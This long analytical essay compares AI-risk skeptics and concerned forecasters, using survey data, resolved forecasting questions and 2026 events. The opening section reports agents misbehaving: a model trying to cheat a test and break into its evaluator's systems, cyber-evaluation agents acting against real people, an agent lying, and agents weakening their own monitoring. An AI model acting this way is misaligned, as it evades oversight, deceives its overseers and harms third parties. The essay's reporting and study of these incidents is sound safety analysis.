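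Both sides accept that the agents did things their developers hadn't intended, and they may even agree on the cause. AISI described a model trying to cheat on a test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it tried to get into the institute's own systems from outside, though it did no damage. Such persistence is close to what the concerned group predicted in 2023, that an AI with almost any goal will tend to get around human oversight, even though the word "persistence" sounds harmless.

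So calling the behavior over-persistence doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. The more important disagreement is about whether agents will keep getting around their limits as they become more capable. If better training and clearer instructions make this less likely, these incidents are ordinary faults in a new product. If the tendency remains, similar incidents will become harder to stop.

They also disagree about how much AI misbehavior goes unnoticed. Dean, one of the 2023 skeptics, argued that systems short of superintelligence "cannot deceive humans well and will be detected." Dean could point out that OpenAI caught the agent that lied. Someone with Verma's concerns would answer that OpenAI can publish only the incidents it has noticed, so the list can't show how many it missed.

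Blake, another skeptic, had wanted evidence of AI doing such things unprompted, and these cases come closer to that than a contrived test does. But the agents were following routine instructions they had interpreted too broadly, so Blake could still think this was far from an AI with plans of its own.

AISI had a more serious incident during a cyber evaluation, when agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI had given them internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, the kind of open testing Ume had doubted anyone would risk. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered their design. By October 1 it could resume most of its work.

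Someone who expects people to respond to warnings will find this encouraging, because the institute acted within weeks. A more worried reader may notice that specialists in testing dangerous AI committed to these precautions only after something had gone wrong. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on whether future failures will also be small enough to learn from.

To find out whether monitoring is good enough, developers could stage violations and count how many their monitors catch. They could also check whether agents interfere with oversight that isn't blocking their task, since over-persistence wouldn't explain that interference. They could measure how many times per thousand tasks agents running each new model break their limits. The number of published cases is much less useful, because it also rises when people use more agents or companies report more openly.

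### Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release, though no law required it to. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Panel members interpreted Anthropic's decision in two ways.

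Those who expected an early restriction took it as evidence that "the dangerous-capability threshold has arrived." They reasoned that if a company thinks its own product is too dangerous to sell, governments will probably soon want a say. They saw new powers under the EU's AI Act, due to take effect that August, as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a late restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than block its publication beforehand.

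The Institute summarizes these arguments without naming the forecasters, and the question was about regulation, so we can't tell which forecasters were more worried about extinction. A forecaster could expect early restrictions because AI is dangerous, and feel safer because of those restrictions. But the decision could alarm people who focus on the fact that a company had built something it considered too risky to release, and reassure people who focus on the fact that it held back.

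The forecasters seem to disagree about what makes governments act. Anthropic's decision brings a restriction closer if governments act once AI reaches a dangerous level, but pushes it further away if they act only when companies fail to restrain themselves.

On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This might have helped to settle the disagreement, since forecasters who expected early restrictions could say it showed that governments were ready to step in. But both models were already public, so the order didn't count under the panel's rules, and it also fitted the other side's view that governments control use and leave publication alone.

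A better test would come if a company announced a similarly capable model and refused to hold it back. If a government blocked the release, that would support the forecasters who thought dangerous abilities were enough to make governments act, though the others could say that voluntary restraint had failed. If governments allowed the release and restricted only who could use the model, the evidence would favor the forecasters who expected restrictions to come late. Neither side will find out what governments would do as long as companies keep holding back their most dangerous models.

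## What keeps the two sides apart if not missing information?

Learning the answer to the 2023 study's best crux question would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned forecaster, so most of the disagreement must come from something else.

### Do they disagree only about timing?

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The median skeptic said 90%, and the median concerned participant said 88%.

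The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

The skeptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Some important tasks might still need people, much as self-driving cars mastered ordinary driving long before the rare cases. Physical skills might lag behind mental ones, and useful training data might run out. People might also decide not to deploy powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The concerned group replied that AI would speed up its own development and could pay or blackmail people to do physical work.

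The same survey asked about three bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years: human extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a fall in the median country's well-being score from about 5.7 to below 4 out of 10. Harm from people misusing AI counted too. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of these outcomes would happen, and the skeptics gave 30%.

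These totals are close, but the two groups were worried about different things. The table shows their median forecasts for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction deliberately | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction deliberately | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
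| Well-being is below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| People deploy powerful AI and well-being is 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| People deploy powerful AI and well-being is above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| People build powerful AI but don't deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody builds powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The skeptics' medians for the six bad outcomes add up to about 7.6%, of which extinction accounts for only 0.06 percentage points. In the concerned group, extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The comparison is rough, because the medians for separate outcomes don't have to add up to the median for all of them combined. But it suggests that the concerned group mostly feared extinction, while the skeptics mostly feared something like a global surveillance state.

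The two groups also disagree about when a bad outcome would be most likely. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of a bad outcome before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the millennium. The skeptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. If most of the danger is more than a century away, people have much longer to prepare, so two forecasters with similar 1,000-year totals could reasonably want very different policies now.

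The concerned group also gave a higher chance of a world with very high well-being, at 38%, nearly three times the skeptics' figure. The skeptics gave about a 46% chance that powerful AI would be developed but would lead to middling well-being or be used by hardly anyone, compared with 14% for the concerned group. So the groups disagree about how much AI will change the world, for better or worse, as well as about when.

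Timing probably explains part of the gap in forecasts for 2100. James, a skeptic, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for later centuries. The best test would have been to ask skeptics how likely a catastrophe would be if AI displaced humans by 2045, but the researchers didn't ask this. The closest question they asked was about explosive economic growth by 2070. Such growth would have raised the forecast of Ash, another skeptic, only to 0.5%. But the question counted only growth under human control, so the answer may understate how much a faster timeline would worry skeptics.

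### Which history should a forecaster start from?

Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans, who had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans would survive alongside something much smarter than they were.

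These starting points lead to very different priors. Suppose humans have existed for 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives about a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next century. A forecaster who thinks AI makes this century 30 times as dangerous as usual would still put the chance of extinction at only about 1%.

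The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the loss of large mammals on most continents. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a third of comparable species died out, and that AI has a 60% chance of becoming the dominant power this century. That gives a 20% chance of extinction, about 600 times the estimate from humanity's survival record. The figures are only illustrative, but the two forecasters are further apart than the groups' medians were, even before considering how AI systems behave.

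One concerned participant's forecast depended on such a comparison. The participant lowered it from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that other human species had fared less badly than expected once *Homo sapiens* arose.

Neither comparison is very good. There was no smarter-than-human AI during those 3,000 centuries, so humanity's survival is weak evidence about that danger. The result of the species comparison depends on which species you choose. Blake, a skeptic, pointed out that nobody has tried to hunt down every last cockroach. Mammoths also had no part in designing humans, whereas people build and train AI.

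In one forum thread, the two sides made some progress by asking what share of its resources AI would need to exterminate humanity, which they could at least try to estimate. Claire, a skeptic, had been thinking of humans as ants, which people mostly leave alone. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if the share were less than 0.1%. Flint, another skeptic, said this would sway him, and Claire thought people might wipe out ants if it took so little of their resources. Pascal thought less than 0.1% would probably be enough if AI had raised world output by 30% a year for more than 30 years, but probably not if growth had been 15%.

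### Does catastrophe need many things to go wrong, or survival need many things to go right?

Teshi, from the concerned group, noticed that the two sides also differed in how they calculated the risk. Skeptics multiplied the chances of everything that had to go wrong, while the concerned group multiplied the chances of everything that had to go right.

Suppose extinction needs four things to go wrong, each with an 18% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is about 0.1%. If survival instead needs three things to go right, each with a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of survival is 73% and the chance of catastrophe is 27%. These results are close to the two groups' starting medians, though none of the individual probabilities looks extreme.

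Forecasters could check themselves by calculating the risk both from the steps to extinction and from the requirements for survival, since a consistent person should get the same answer both ways. Someone who lists steps to extinction may overlook other routes to it, or forget that one failure makes the next more likely. A list of requirements for survival may include things that people could survive without. Wesley, from the concerned group, thought humanity would be fine if researchers solved two particular problems in AI safety, but still gave it about an even chance of being fine if they didn't.

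One skeptic answered a series of questions by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and multiplied the resulting probabilities, which gave about a hundredth of their existing forecast. They then lowered the forecast only from 0.2% to 0.1%, so they evidently didn't fully trust the result.

Wesley and Blake argued about these starting points in a video call. Wesley compared humanity to a driver with a stuck accelerator who hasn't crashed yet. Blake said a crash wouldn't be surprising, but that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. Blake also found it suspicious that the dangerous period matched the lifetimes of people now alive.

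The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, which is an obvious reason to single out this century rather than treat dangerous AI as equally likely to appear in any century. That weakens the objection, though Blake could still say that AI would need much longer to become capable of killing everyone.

Blake also conceded that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time. Wesley couldn't see how this led to a forecast of one in a thousand. When the moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for millions of unforeseen possibilities, Wesley asked why nearly all of those should leave humans alive, and Blake had no clear answer. Wesley compared the possibilities to random arrangements of atoms, most of which wouldn't include humans. That comparison is weak, because humanity begins this century alive, numerous and able to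 defend itself.

### How much should an untested argument count?

Many skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be wary of them, and Blake pointed to earlier scares that had come to little, such as the "population bomb" and the Y2K computer bug. When the researchers asked Stella, from the concerned group, for the skeptics' best arguments, one she gave was that long chains of reasoning without direct evidence are often wrong.

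Wesley denied that the case for concern was long or complicated. Wesley argued that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, that they seem to be making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want.

The skeptics relied on untested theories too. Dean argued that deception uses up resources, so a deceptive AI would perform worse than an honest one. James expected people, helped by friendly AIs, to respond to dangerous AI like an immune system. Another skeptic thought that AI trained on human data would absorb human values. Nobody had shown any of this for AI smarter than people. Each side seems to have wanted demonstrations mainly of the claims it already found surprising, so their standards of evidence may differ partly because they started with different beliefs.

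The median skeptic's forecast would have stayed at 1% or below after a positive finding on the METR question, which suggests that the lack of a demonstration isn't the main thing keeping the two sides apart. A few skeptics did expect that such a finding would make them much more worried. Gus's forecast, for example, would have risen from 0.5% to 5%.

Many skeptics had other reasons for doubt. Ike noted that about three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live in rural areas at a subsistence level, and that they alone would make up more than seven million survivors. Pascal replied that an AI could spend years building a world in which few people lived out of reach. The two sides also disagreed about whether governments would respond in time. Kim, a skeptic, was encouraged that governments were already paying attention, while Riley, from the concerned group, cited near misses with nuclear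 weapons and the poor response to climate change.

The study's forecasts roughly indicate how much the difficulty of killing everyone contributes to the disagreement. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the groups' median forecasts was about a third smaller for AI killing 60% of humanity than for existential catastrophe.

### Have the skeptics just not heard the arguments?

Field (2025) suggests in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 of them, about a tenth, replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

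Many respondents didn't know basic ideas from the safety literature. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

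People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some make a career of it, so even this weak link may not mean that learning the arguments makes people worried. The safety researchers in the survey were both the most familiar with these ideas and the most concerned, and most of them came from the fellowship program that funded Field's work.

Field also tested whether reading changed people's minds. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

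Newcomers did change their minds in Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the five alignment researchers named in the 2023 study's question about experts changing their minds. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. A short session of audience questions followed.

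About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
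|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no comparison group, and people answered right after hearing Soares, so some may have felt pressure to agree. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The experts' average fell because just two people lowered their estimates.

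This is compatible with the 2023 result. Newcomers have more to learn from a set of arguments than people who already know them, and the 2023 skeptics could summarize most of the concerned group's case. So unfamiliarity may explain the views of many people who haven't studied AI risk, but it can't explain much of the gap between the two groups in that study. The Harvard result also doesn't show that Soares was right, since a good skeptical speaker might have moved the same newcomers the other way.

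The Harvard study is harder to reconcile with Field's survey, in which less informed respondents were less worried. At Harvard, people with little knowledge began about as worried as everyone else and ended up more worried than the experts. The results probably differ because of who took part. Someone who knows little about AI risk but goes to hear about a book with that title is probably already uneasy, whereas an AI researcher may know little about the subject because it never seemed worth looking into.

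### Do the two sides have different values?

The two sides could also disagree because they care about different things. In *Why They Disagree*, three business school researchers used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk to find the underlying claims on which each pair of speakers disagreed.

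About 40% of these underlying disagreements were about what causes what, and another 26% were about what will happen. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually, with good AI systems protecting people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI to modify itself in ways nobody can make permanently safe, and thinks there will be no second chance.

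The method can find disagreements about values, which made up about a third of the disagreements in the podcast's debate over AI companions. But people have little reason to disagree about values when they debate whether humanity will die out, because almost everyone thinks that would be terrible. Values may matter more for policy, since two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1% can disagree about how much to sacrifice to reduce it.

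The researchers say the 2023 study supports their conclusion that the dispute isn't mainly moral. That support is weak because participants were mostly asked for probabilities, which gave them little reason to argue about values. The podcast's guests also aren't a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated.

Still, the podcast analysis and Field's survey point to a similar disagreement. Optimistic guests tended to describe AI as something people design, without drives of its own, while pessimistic guests expected behavior its makers couldn't foresee or control. Field found that respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think humans could always turn them off. Some of the 2023 skeptics also expected AI to remain more like a tool. This belief affects which history seems relevant,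 since a tool has more in common with earlier technologies than with a new species.

### Could careers, friends or personality explain it?

Each side mostly trusted its own experts, so social influences may also help keep them apart. People who work on AI safety may have friends, jobs and a sense of purpose that depend on the risk being serious. Superforecasters built their reputations on being cautious about dramatic predictions, and may be embarrassed to make one. It is also more comfortable to believe that life will go on much as before.

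The two groups' work may also have given them different habits of thought. Superforecasters practiced on questions that stayed open for months, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy. Safety researchers spend their days looking for ways that AI could go wrong. Both habits are useful at work, but either could mislead someone making forecasts about 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that skeptics might be more conscientious, because they spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But the researchers didn't measure anyone's personality, and the concerned participants may just have been busier.

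Other people's views did influence some forecasts. One skeptic doubled a forecast because most other participants' were higher. Another realized that they expected future events to raise their forecast, which meant it was already too low, and increased it tenfold. The same person later described "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes" and raised the forecast again, admitting there was little logic behind the change. When a forecast has so little basis, social pressure and temperament can easily push it up or down.

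None of this shows which side is wrong, because people can have bad motives for believing something true. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest testing whether the two groups also differ in how much they trust theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately. If the skeptics were just as wary of long arguments about economics or pandemics, their training or temperament would likely explain it. If they were wary only of arguments about AI, their beliefs about AI would be the more likely cause.

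## Who has been more accurate, and have the two sides moved since 2023?

The two groups disagree about which arguments to trust, so it makes sense to check whose forecasts have come true. Nobody can do that yet for the 2100 forecasts, but the 2022 tournament and the 2023 study also included questions about the 2020s, and some of these now have answers.

### The first 38 answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 tournament questions that had been resolved by the middle of that year. The questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public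 did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Still, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't beat the trend rule.

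The two groups tied overall but differed clearly in accuracy on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
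| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median forecast for an Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

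The experts' probabilities for these four results were between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in AI models, so anyone who failed to foresee it was likely to get all four wrong. Together, the results probably favor the experts by a factor much closer to 3 than to 65, which is roughly the product of the four ratios. A factor of 65 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but multiplying the ratios is only valid if the results are independent.

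The experts' advantage on AI also didn't carry over to climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The climate experts were mostly different people from the AI experts, but both sets of experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, where progress sped up, but less accurate on climate technology, where it didn't.

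Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a different group predicted too much progress on one of the benchmarks it forecast.

### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant.

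This evidence is weaker than it may seem. There were only 38 questions, and many were about events that almost everyone correctly thought unlikely, so it is hard to tell good forecasters from average ones. Few of the questions were about AI. A real link between accuracy and views of AI risk could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, neither side can currently claim that the best forecasters in the tournament agreed with it on extinction.

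The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress should matter to anyone whose low forecast of risk depended on slow progress. Most superforecasters' forecasts apparently didn't depend on it much, since their median forecast of extinction rose only to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070.

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

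### Which of the 2023 questions have answers?

Only one of the 37 possible cruxes in the 2023 study clearly has an answer, and neither side expected to care about it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether by 2030 an AI system would be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. An AI would count as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

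This happened at least twice in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day with several proof-checking programs.

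The Riemann proof was a joint effort. Alpöge describes steering the search and credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to an account summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Someone strict about the wording could dispute how many of the key pieces came from Claude, but that would be much harder to do for Navier–Stokes. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers will make the final ruling, but it is hard to see how they could answer no.

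The skeptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had, so they did better on the only question settled so far. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters from the tournament, where superforecasters had been the more pessimistic group about AI's progress in mathematics. But the skeptics answered this question in spring 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and one question isn't enough to tell which group forecasts AI better.

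Judging by the forecasters' 2023 answers, the news should hardly have changed anyone's view of the risk. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 20% if AI solved one of these problems and about 24% if it didn't. The skeptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't, and at least half of those who answered wouldn't have changed their forecast. Some people outside the study have taken the Riemann proof more seriously. In the subtitle of an article, Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

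The participants could now react more strongly than they had predicted without being inconsistent. They had ten minutes to imagine a solution arriving before 2030, and may have pictured one in 2029. Two solutions by 2026 are stronger evidence of fast progress than one in 2029.

The table shows where some of the other questions stand.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (skeptical) | Status in December 2026 |
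|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving one of the listed mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Happened |
| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | Open, but close |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost $10 million or more after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Open, but arguable |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Open until a test in 2030 |
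| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Open |
| A leading model shows that it can keep up a deception of human experts | 15% | 5% | Open |
| AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | Open |
| Half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a security breach kills or injures 100 people | 20% | 10% | Open |
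| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 5% | 5% | Open until a poll in January 2030 |

The two questions that mattered most to each side's own group can't be settled yet. One requires the organizers to survey the tournament's superforecasters again in 2030, and the other depends on whether the five alignment researchers halve their estimates by then.

### Why the coding question is still open

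Current models can write long programs. The research group Epoch AI asks models to rebuild existing software without seeing the original code or using the internet, then checks the result with tests the models never see. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI thinks the hardest programs in this set would take a human engineer months.

But the 2023 question requires AI to produce bug-free code "reliably". One success doesn't show reliability, and passing every test doesn't prove that a program has no bugs. The prediction market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* is based on a similar challenge from the AI critic Gary Marcus. Its creator dropped the strict standard, calling it "silly" and "untestable". Under the looser standard, the 2023 question might already have an answer.

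This question matters more than the mathematics one, at least to the concerned group. Their median forecast of catastrophe was 25% if AI could write such code and 16% if it couldn't. The skeptics' was 0.12% either way. But both groups thought AI would probably gain this ability, so neither should be much surprised by it.

### Has a developer tried to disable a power-seeking AI?

This was one of the most informative questions in the study for the skeptics, and it covers more than its name suggests. "Power-seeking" includes an AI hacking on its own initiative, taking large amounts of computing power, or getting around its developers' attempts to limit what it does. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in 2026 arguably did the last of these.

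A yes also requires the developer to try to "disable or destroy" the system, and the case for that is weak. Stopping one agent mid-task or tightening its permissions leaves the underlying model running for everyone else. Someone who counts each agent as a separate system could disagree.

If the answer turns out to be yes, the cause will probably be an incident much milder than the skeptics had in mind, so they could reasonably raise their forecasts by less than they had said they would.

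### Can AI forecast better than superforecasters?

The 2023 question calls for a contest in 2030 on 100 questions. Half must be about topics with a long record of data, such as the price of oil, and half about topics without one, such as a close mayoral election in a small town.

AI already does about as well as strong human forecasters in some comparisons. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

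In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling superforecasters "bullish". Many of them thought an AI win on this benchmark wouldn't mean much, because it has many questions about weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps more than judgment. The human score dates from 2024 and came from different questions. With several AI systems tested every two weeks, one might eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has a reason to play down such a result, but these are fair criticisms of the benchmark. The 2023 version is a better test because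 it requires half of the questions to have no long history of data.

A win for AI in 2030 would raise the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned group's from 21% to 26%.

### A larger panel

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published a follow-up survey of the same 22 people, which would be the obvious way to find out whether the two camps have moved. The closest substitute is its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI roughly every month since June 2025.

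Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, including highly cited AI researchers, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. They looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with weeks of work in the two earlier studies.

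The researchers didn't choose the panel's experts for expecting a catastrophe, or its superforecasters for being skeptical about AI risk, so the two groups don't correspond to the earlier concerned and skeptical groups. The experts' views vary widely, and the typical expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of the big AI companies do.

In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect more progress. The experts disagreed more with one another than with the superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and this happened about a year later. The median expert had given it a 60% chance, while a quarter of the experts had given it more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

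The panel has underestimated AI on other questions too. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. The gain was smaller than it sounds, because, as a reader pointed out, GPT-5.2 solved five problems out of 15 and earlier models had together already solved three.

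### Superforecasters now expect more from AI

In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used the writer Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10, the maximum. The table shows the average level expected by people who answered both times, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

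| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. The outcome superforecasters most often picked as most likely rose from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026. The table covers the same people in both years, so new participants can't explain the change. The average shift was modest. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

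On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, although the definition and many of the participants were different.

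The panel also forecast the length of software tasks AI can complete, which METR measures by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both expected the record to be about three and a half hours at the end of 2026, up from one and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos at three hours and six minutes.

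### Does expecting more from AI mean fearing it more?

Silver's scale doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's overall impact on the United States to be positive over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. So the superforecasters may have raised their ratings because they expect more benefits.

The best source for forecasts of danger is the panel's survey of May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median forecasts.

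| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute's summary gives these medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have become more worried about a catastrophe on this scale. The figures don't show whether experts have, either. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave the same kind of catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100 without assuming rapid progress, which is higher than the panel's experts gave even when assuming it. The most likely reason is that the panel includes many economists and policy specialists, not that AI experts have become less worried.

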